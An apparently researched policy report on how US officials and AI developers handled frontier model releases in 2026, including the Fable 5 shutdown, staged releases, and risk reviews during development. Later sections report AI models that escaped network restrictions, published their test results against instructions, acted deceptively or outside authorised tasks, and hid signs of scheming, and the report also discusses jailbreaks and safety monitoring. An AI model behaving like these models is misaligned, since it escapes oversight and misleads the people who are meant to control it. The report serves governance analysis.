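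The administration has since added other measures but has not publicly changed the 30-day period. A draft order for a self-regulatory body for AI companies stalled in the summer, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On October 9, the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. On December 3, it met six companies that have signed the AI accord, a separate agreement with the administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors could help the companies' boards learn more about models during development, but none of the announced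 milestones requires anyone to tell the government sooner.

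## The Fable 5 shutdown: intervention after release

Ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the government stopped a frontier model that customers were already using. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations to use in defending software. On June 12, the Commerce Department put export controls on both models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Fable 5 came back 19 days later, on July 1.

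Anthropic gave its account in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and, after the controls ended, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Herrera and Nolan reconstructed the first week in *The week that changed AI* (2026), using interviews with people on several sides.

| Date in 2026 (Eastern Time) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
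| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury secretary about a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| June 12, by 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
| June 14 | Anthropic's technical staff arrive in Washington |
| June 16 | Talks end with the controls still in place |
| June 26 | Commerce allows selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 |
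| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### What officials knew before June 9

Officials had a good deal of information before the release. In the preceding weeks, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks. Anthropic also warned at launch that people would probably find narrower jailbreaks, since no developer seems able to prevent them all.

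The available evidence suggests that officials did not object to the launch. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the June 9 date several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that it had explicit approval. An administration official complained in the same article that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway, which implies that the risk was not secret.

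Officials also claimed that Anthropic had failed to honour the executive order. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said the government had told Anthropic this release would be the order's first test case. But the agencies had until August to design the process, and the launch came seven days after the signing, too soon for a 30-day preview.

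Some officials were already worried about who had access to Mythos. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, a syndicated Washington Post story, reports that the administration had approved access for 111 organisations, and that Anthropic then disclosed it had given access to about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut off the company's access. Officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA still pushed for export controls, while others in the administration urged caution. The White House says it threatened Anthropic with controls at that point, but a person close to Anthropic says the first threat came on June 12.

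### From a phone call to an order

In the week Fable 5 launched, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got past some of the model's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. The government heard about it when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy stressed he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models. By the next morning, at least five other companies had called officials.

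The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. David Sacks wrote in a post, recounted by Fortune (2026), that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade the company. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no details. Anthropic's side denies that the company ever refused to fix anything.

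Both accounts could describe the same conversations. Anthropic told officials that the bypass was minor, and officials who thought it was an emergency may well have heard that as a refusal. The company's technical experts did not reach Washington until Sunday night, which officials saw as another sign that the company wasn't taking the matter seriously. Anthropic says the experts had been meeting officials by video throughout the weekend.

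The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. This one applied worldwide. It also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, because US rules treat giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to cut off Americans as well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented.

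In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports an Anthropic spokesperson's statement that officials had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations about Fable. If so, the company was trying to address the jailbreak while the government acted partly on a separate concern about foreign military intelligence. That concern would also better explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already had fewer safeguards to get past.

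Lawyers disagree about whether the order was lawful. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority plausible. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog gives two reasons to doubt it. A customer who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the model's weights or code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign companies can use large numbers of answers to train a copy of the model. Anthropic never challenged the order in court, but one of its customers did.

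### How serious was the weakness?

The government was concerned that Fable 5 contained the abilities of a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. If its safeguards failed, anyone could use those abilities to attack banks or other critical systems. Officials told Fox Business that the workaround had opened up the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. They did not see other companies' models as national security threats, because none was as capable as Mythos. On this view, waiting for someone to cause damage would have been reckless.

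Anthropic replied that Amazon had accessed only routine defensive abilities. Anthropic repeated Amazon's work with other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration in Amazon's report of how to exploit a vulnerability.

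Many security experts agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter, published on June 14, that asked the administration to reverse course and argued that security research should lead to better products, not bans. Alex Stamos, the first signatory and formerly Facebook's security chief, compared the government's response to giving the death penalty for a speeding ticket.

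On Amazon's specific finding, Anthropic has the better evidence. It ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models, so others could check. It also reports that CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the shutdown and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The claim that the workaround gave access to the model's full abilities comes only from unnamed officials. A more serious bypass could still have existed undiscovered, and officials who distrusted the company had some reason to give that possibility more weight.

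### What kind of failure was it?

The shutdown had little to do with missing information. Officials knew the release date, had tested the safeguards, and knew the safeguards would have gaps. Amazon found this particular gap after the launch, but Anthropic had already told everyone to expect gaps like it.

The two sides disagreed about what the finding meant. Such disagreements are normal in security work, and Anthropic notes that the industry has no common scale for how bad a jailbreak is. The larger failure was that nobody had agreed on how to settle them. There was no severity threshold for withdrawing a model, no minimum notice, and no rule about who had to test a disputed claim first. The shutdown came less than two days after Jassy's call. The Treasury received the warning, Commerce signed the order, and, near the end, the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve Fable's return, according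 to Capacity (2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control office, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He named CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments, and said that letters of this kind need no sign-off from other departments. Officials either made the evaluation after Jassy's call, which gave them about a day, or made it before the release and still didn't object. In either case, earlier access to the model would not have been enough.

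That judgement could change if the government published an assessment showing a danger Anthropic had missed. Four House members from both parties asked for the technical evidence on June 18, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. They also asked whether Commerce had compared Fable with other models, what criteria it would use to restore access, and who would decide.

### Nineteen days before or after release

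If Anthropic had instead held Fable 5 back for 19 days, it would have released the model on June 28. By July 1 customers would have had three days of use, the same as they actually got. The effects would still have been quite different, because customers start to rely on a model as soon as they have it.

Michael Semick, a Seattle entrepreneur who was using Fable to build software for his new company, told the Washington Post that losing it would slow him down but not stop him. Other Claude models remained available. According to Mondaq, Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on June 23, alleging that the loss had significantly affected its business. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the withdrawal of Mythos 5 also weakened allied countries' cyber defences. These effects followed only three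 days of general access, and far more companies would have built the model into their work after three months.

An unexpected shutdown also makes customers less willing to rely on the next model. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) warned that restrictions could limit the worldwide adoption that Anthropic's and OpenAI's value depends on. A foreign company can plan around a known waiting period much more easily than around an order that may come without notice.

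On the other hand, a waiting period delays every model, while shutdowns are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each day of waiting does users 1 unit of harm and each day of interruption does 3, because they have to move their work elsewhere and back. A 19-day interruption then does 57 units of harm. Even if a 19-day wait always prevented a shutdown, it would be worth imposing on every model only if more than one in three would otherwise be shut down. For a five-day wait, the threshold is about one in eleven. These figures leave out harm from the flaw itself. If the weakness had been as bad as officials feared, attackers would have had three days to use it, and a wait would look much better.

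Amazon found the problem within two days of the launch, so a short delay might have been enough to find it beforehand. Official testers had worked for weeks and are not known to have reported the same weakness, though they may have seen similar ones and thought them minor. Giving a few more companies the version with its safeguards a week early might therefore have helped more than giving the same testers another week. But someone would still have had to decide whether the finding was serious enough to stop the launch.

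### The terms for restoring access

Mythos 5 returned first. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide it to more than 100 US institutions and to its own foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls four days later. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

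- detect and address security risks proactively
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Commerce can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. According to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" is an odd word for a voluntary system because it suggests that Anthropic needed the government's permission.

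Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The settlement still affects users, because the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with company staff to help the evaluators. It did not commit to a number of days. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, so the next warning would depend less on a chance remark.

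Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to obtain. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first two. With a shared scale, the two sides could have argued about something more specific on June 12, but they would still have had to decide what score justifies a shutdown.

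### The Atlantic Council's proposed reforms

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wants the government to settle that question in advance. It proposed that Commerce publish criteria for restricting a released model, and that Congress then write them into law. The criteria should cover which capabilities trigger a review, what separates a fixable bug from a national security emergency, how much notice a company gets, and how it can appeal. The government could keep technical details classified. The August framework, still unpublished, has not provided such criteria.

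Its second proposal would set each agency's role in law. CAISI would review models, the export-control office could restrict a model only if CAISI had issued a written finding, and CISA would supply information about threats. Under this system, CAISI would have had to test Amazon's claim before the export-control office could act on it. But CAISI would need more money and staff, and companies might share less with it if their disclosures could lead to a ban. The Atlantic Council therefore argues that the thresholds for review should not depend on information that companies volunteer.

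The third is a standard of evidence for emergencies. Before suspending public access to a model, the government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

The 30-day limit would not have shortened the 19-day shutdown. The evidence standard probably would have prevented it, since Anthropic knew of no harmful result from any jailbreak of Fable 5. But the standard may be too strict for a worse case. If testers found a universal jailbreak in a model like Fable 5, officials would have good reason to act before anyone used the jailbreak, when there was not yet any "ongoing" harm. A standard that also allowed action against a demonstrated and imminent danger, confirmed by CAISI, would cover that case without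 letting officials take a product offline over an untested report.

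## Staged release: Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone at once, and the export-control order ended all access three days later. In a staged release, a developer starts with a small group of customers and adds more as evidence comes in. If a problem appears, the developer can stop adding customers or withdraw the model from the few who have it, which is much less disruptive than a general shutdown.

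In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could fix their software. In June, OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and released it to everyone 13 days later.

### What a small group of customers can reveal

A developer that stages a release has to decide which customers get access first, what to monitor, and which findings would stop the expansion. It also has to know whose agreement it needs before the next stage.

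OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes filters that check each answer as the model writes it. In higher-risk cases, the system can pause while a larger model reads the conversation and decides whether to withhold the answer. Repeated warnings can lead to a review of the whole account, which helps OpenAI tell a persistent attacker from a security researcher who asks similar questions. OpenAI also wanted the first customers to report when the filters interfered with legitimate work.

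Obvious reasons to stop expanding access would be a serious flaw that engineers can't quickly repair, stolen access, or a customer using the model for attacks. Neither company seems to have published a list of such findings. Anthropic said general release required much stronger safeguards. OpenAI said officials supported a wider launch unless the extra testing raised concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

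A limited release is much better at revealing common problems than rare ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a preview reaches 20 companies with 500 users each, and each user makes 50 requests a day. If the filters wrongly block one harmless request in 1,000, they will block about 500 on the first day, and the developer will soon know what kinds of work they disrupt. But if one user in 50,000 is a serious attacker, the preview has only an 18% chance of including one. The real chance would be lower, because the developer picked companies it trusts. A general release to 100 million people would include about 2,000 attackers.

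A preview is therefore a good test of how much the safeguards annoy honest users, but a developer still needs testers who try to break the safeguards, because a preview is a poor test of how well they resist determined attackers. A preview also can't fully show what happens when thousands of organisations and criminals use a model at the same time, though Mythos Preview gave an early sign of one such effect.

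### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it still had to develop safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw.

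Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. The project had 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and was discussing the model's capabilities with US officials. Simon Willison, a software developer and independent blogger, agreed with the decision to restrict access in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

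By May 22, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, with these results:

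| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people so far | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Known to have a patch | 75 |

The 530 include 175 flaws that Anthropic reported without checking first. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic expected many more patches and thought it had missed some that had already been made. Companies could patch their own code faster. Users of Claude Security, a product that then ran on a weaker public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

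These are Anthropic's own figures, but they make a good case for giving defenders a head start. They also suggest that this head start was too short for much open-source software. Anthropic expected its scan to yield nearly 3,900 confirmed serious flaws, and maintainers had patched about 2% of that number 18 days before Fable 5 made a similar model public. More time would have helped, and so would more people to write patches. Laboratory tests of the model would not have revealed this bottleneck. A government that learns of such a bottleneck can act on it, for example by funding maintainers or telling its agencies to install updates sooner.

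On June 2, Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The expansion followed several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry and the US government.

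In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it still lacked the safeguards for a general release, yet it released Fable 5 seven days later. Testers had already been attacking Fable 5's safeguards for weeks. But Anthropic had not specified in its public posts on Glasswing what test the safeguards had to pass, so a government or hospital reading them could not have predicted the release date.

The public's wait ended after nine weeks, but staged access has since become permanent for some uses. On October 6, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into one of three access tiers, which qualifying security teams can apply for.

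### GPT-5.6: from the first briefings to general release

The first stage of OpenAI's release was less planned. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | OpenAI begins previewing GPT-5.6 to officials |
| June 3 | Private testers get access to attack its safeguards |
| June 24 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discusses the release with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman |
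| June 26 | Limited preview opens to about 20 companies |
| July 7 | Axios reports that the Commerce Department has approved a broad launch |
| July 9 | General release |

Altman met White House officials about the model in early June. OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the release but, Axios reports, did not expect the government to approve each customer. The request came from the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

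So officials had about a month's notice, but OpenAI still learned the terms very late. Two days before the preview, Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. It isn't clear whether officials could run their own tests during that month or only saw what OpenAI showed them. Either way, more notice wouldn't have helped much unless the agencies also agreed sooner on who had to sign off.

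### Who approved the customers?

OpenAI's public account is milder than the reports of what Altman told his staff. The company wrote that it was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the company, this meant in practice that it shared names and the government gave feedback.

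Altman described a stronger role for officials in an internal memo, writing that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview, according to Quartz (2026). The Information broke the story in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* (Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, also citing The Information, reports that Lutnick warned OpenAI not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies, even after the company had shared its plans with senior officials.

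Altman's public remarks fit the memo better than the company's blog post. He wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*. The memo and the blog post are compatible if OpenAI proposed the partners and officials could reject any of them, which seems the most likely arrangement. OpenAI did not name the partners.

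### What changed in 13 days

CAISI tested GPT-5.6 further during the preview, but its findings are not public. OpenAI also sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The Commerce Department then approved the broad launch, according to *OpenAI gets US govt's approval for broad rollout of advanced GPT-5.6 model* (Business Standard), a Reuters summary of an Axios report. On July 9, Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but gave no details (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

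OpenAI published a system card at each stage, so outsiders can look for changes themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) records the company's judgement that the safeguards were sufficient "for the preview period". In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July 9, the company judged them sufficient for general release. The later card contains several other additions:

- Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Users can retry a blocked request on a weaker model.
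- Individual members of OpenAI's programme for verified security workers must turn on stronger account security to keep access to its most cyber-capable models.
- OpenAI is taking extra steps to restrict access by high-risk organisations and in high-risk countries.

The last of these would address the government's fear that foreign military intelligence might use such models, though OpenAI doesn't say the talks led to it. Some of the measures may also have been in place before June 26 but missing from the first card.

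Other results barely changed. On OpenAI's test set for cyber misuse, its monitoring system caught 81.6% of high-risk cases in the June card and 80.6% in the July card. The most impressive fix came before the preview and was already in the June card. OpenAI's automated attacks had produced a universal jailbreak that succeeded on 10% of hacking tasks, and new safeguards cut this to zero.

Human testers probably did more to find weaknesses than the 20 companies did. Four private firms attacked the safeguards for over a month from June 3. They could see the monitoring system's reasoning, which a real attacker couldn't. OpenAI says it fixed everything they found before the general launch. Most of this work could have been done without a preview, since it started three weeks earlier, but the preview gave OpenAI two more weeks to fix problems before the general launch.

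UK AISI's results were worse. It tested the safeguards in several rounds, which the card doesn't date, and found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some allowed long tasks, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks it received, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

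OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, so a universal jailbreak was not enough to stop the expansion. Less than four weeks before approving the release, the Commerce Department had acted against Fable 5 over a reported weakness that Anthropic considered much narrower. Officials may have treated GPT-5.6 more leniently because it was somewhat less capable than Mythos 5, or because they trusted OpenAI more. It isn't clear whether they had seen UK AISI's findings. Without a published rule for when to stop a release, outsiders can't tell whether the government applied the same standard to both companies.

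### The dispute over choosing trusted partners

OpenAI accepted the preview as the fastest way to a broad release, but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". It argued that limited access keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, defenders and foreign partners. Axios reported on the same day the month of briefings and the 20-company limit, so the company was objecting more to the government's control over access than to early contact with officials. Altman later said he thought government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next review to go more smoothly.

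Others worry about how a government could use this control. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, who co-wrote the plan for a voluntary testing window, has criticised an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. As with the August framework, officials could quietly favour one AI developer over another. If they approve each customer, they could also favour some of the companies that use the models. There is no public evidence of favouritism with GPT-5.6, but it would be hard to detect because the customers' names and the approval criteria are secret.

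In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) calls the list of approved organisations potentially the most consequential part of the process. By her count, roughly 100 organisations had access to restricted models in August, under unpublished criteria. She warns that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place on the list. Like the Atlantic Council, she wants published criteria and a right of appeal.

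Starting with large organisations makes sense when the model is used to find flaws, because a repair by Microsoft or Mozilla protects everyone who installs the update, including small firms that never see the model. This reason is weaker for GPT-5.6, a general-purpose product that the preview companies could presumably use for ordinary programming as well as security. Their lead of up to 13 days over competitors is probably too short to matter much. A lead of several months would be worth a lot more and would give companies a strong incentive to lobby for a place on the list.

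Foreign defenders also benefit from patches to shared software, but they can't use the model to check systems that only they run, such as a national hospital network. Glasswing's June expansion partly addressed this. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was due to get access too, though the terms were still under negotiation. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that OpenAI expanded its preview worldwide only when it announced the general release date. Foreign customers therefore probably gained little from the first stage.

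Despite these costs, a limited release lets some people outside the developer and the government use a model while tests continue, which a complete hold does not. The GPT-5.6 preview delayed general public access by at most 13 days, and by less if OpenAI would have staggered the launch anyway. The limit covered all three models, although OpenAI described Terra as comparable to GPT-5.5, which was already public. Officials had some reason for caution because OpenAI rated all three as highly capable in cybersecurity, but they could have allowed the release of Luna or Terra first while they finished testing Sol.

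The government could also protect security without choosing each customer itself. It could publish eligibility rules, let the developer select anyone who meets them, and keep the right to reject an organisation for a stated security reason. Anthropic's October access tiers come closer to this, since security teams can apply instead of waiting for an invitation. But Anthropic still decides who qualifies, and a company that chooses its own partners may favour its best customers.

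## Assessments during development at OpenAI and Anthropic

By the time a staged release begins, the model is finished and its developer has been testing and using it for weeks. Reviewers who followed the model during those weeks would already know most of what they needed by the day it was ready to ship. Their final review could then cover only what had changed since their last check, and might take days instead of a month.

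OpenAI and Anthropic both assess risk during development. OpenAI reviews each model before it moves to the next stage. Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports, and in 2026 it let METR study its internal data for 11 weeks.

### OpenAI's reviews between stages

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says that before staff use a model, and again before its release, it reviews whether the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can reach.

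During research, OpenAI relies on containment because it can't yet trust the model to behave well. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Employees can then give the model access to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. After that, the company depends more on monitoring and on the model's own behaviour.

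OpenAI also gathers evidence between reviews. It tracks signs of misbehaviour during a training run, as its *How we measure alignment* describes, and reruns fixed sets of tests on each new generation to see where a model has got worse.

Watching a model during training can reveal things that a test of the finished version would miss. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues note that the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of its training. They also warn that signs of scheming can appear midway through training and then disappear because the model has learned to word its reasoning innocuously or leave it out.

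OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Both bodies are part of the organisation whose model is under review.

### Safety cases and the September pause

OpenAI now wants its staff to write down why it is safe to continue a training run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The full version of this documentation is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough for a stated use. The paper calls safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power an "aspirational north star".

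Eight days earlier, on September 20, one of OpenAI's own safety cases had failed when a research model got around network restrictions during a training exercise and gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and the second held only in part. Staff got an alert, but an automatic stop failed, and they shut the run down by hand two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

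That was slow by OpenAI's own standards. In August it had told its teams to pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that a serious security alert was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this doesn't help if staff take hours to decide to give one.

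The written assumptions were still useful because OpenAI could see which one had failed and knew what to fix and retest before restarting. An outsider with the same list could have asked in advance how OpenAI had tested the network restrictions.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28, Reuters reported that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

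This is probably the clearest public example of a developer stopping a release because of its own tests. The delay for customers was also fairly short. They would have got GPT-6.1 in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out between 17 and 47 days later, on November 17.

A rule that requires reporting only at launch leaves out some of the models that worried their developer most. It would have missed GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI did not launch but still has and may use or learn from. The same is true of another unreleased model, which OpenAI pulled back in July over safety concerns. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, that model had ignored instructions to keep its test results private and had published them online.

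### What governments learned from OpenAI

OpenAI published all three of its main findings from August and September, or confirmed them, fairly quickly:

| Finding | When OpenAI knew | When the public knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Astra might have "Critical" cyber capability | August 7 | August 18 |
| A research model had got around network restrictions | September 20 | Late September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in alignment tests | Not public | September 28 |

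A government that relied on public information would have learned of all three before any customer had the models. That is better than learning from a system card on launch day. But OpenAI chose what to disclose and when, and officials who read these announcements got conclusions with little supporting evidence.

It isn't public whether OpenAI told any government sooner. It may have told CAISI under their agreement, and in July it told the European Commission about the Hugging Face break-in before announcing it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which sets out how it meets its EU and Californian duties, covers internally used models in only some cases. In those cases OpenAI assesses the risk that a model will get around human oversight, which would include the September incident but not, for example, an employee misusing a model to plan an attack. California's quarterly summaries of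 internal-use risk could fill part of this gap, though they might arrive up to three months late.

OpenAI has also published a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with six initial reports, according to its *Safety Systems* page. Such reports could help officials compare incidents over time, but they come only after something has gone wrong.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Unlike system cards, Anthropic's risk reports cover a type of risk and can apply to several models. The pilot report, from summer 2025, covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also argued that the assessment would apply to future models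 within a specified scope. The company doesn't have to build the whole argument again for a new model within that scope.

METR has also reviewed two later reports, from February and August 2026. Between the two, Anthropic released Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without waiting for the next report. System cards provide some updates between reports. For instance, the cards for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 include new estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up.

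METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about AI automating AI research, and said on May 8 that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and pointed to its own earlier research showing that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it.

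Outsiders could not easily check the February report because it drew heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and the staff survey among this evidence. METR had seen some of it through other work with Anthropic.

METR's second review, in November, found that the August report had understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating. Both reviews came more than two months after the reports they covered, which is about the time between Anthropic's main releases. METR published its criticism of the February report a month after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners. Officials who waited for an independent review of a risk report would usually get it after the next model was out.

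### METR's 11 weeks with Anthropic's data

METR was faster when it worked with Anthropic's data directly. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and it published the results a week later. Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for future ones, and interviews with staff.

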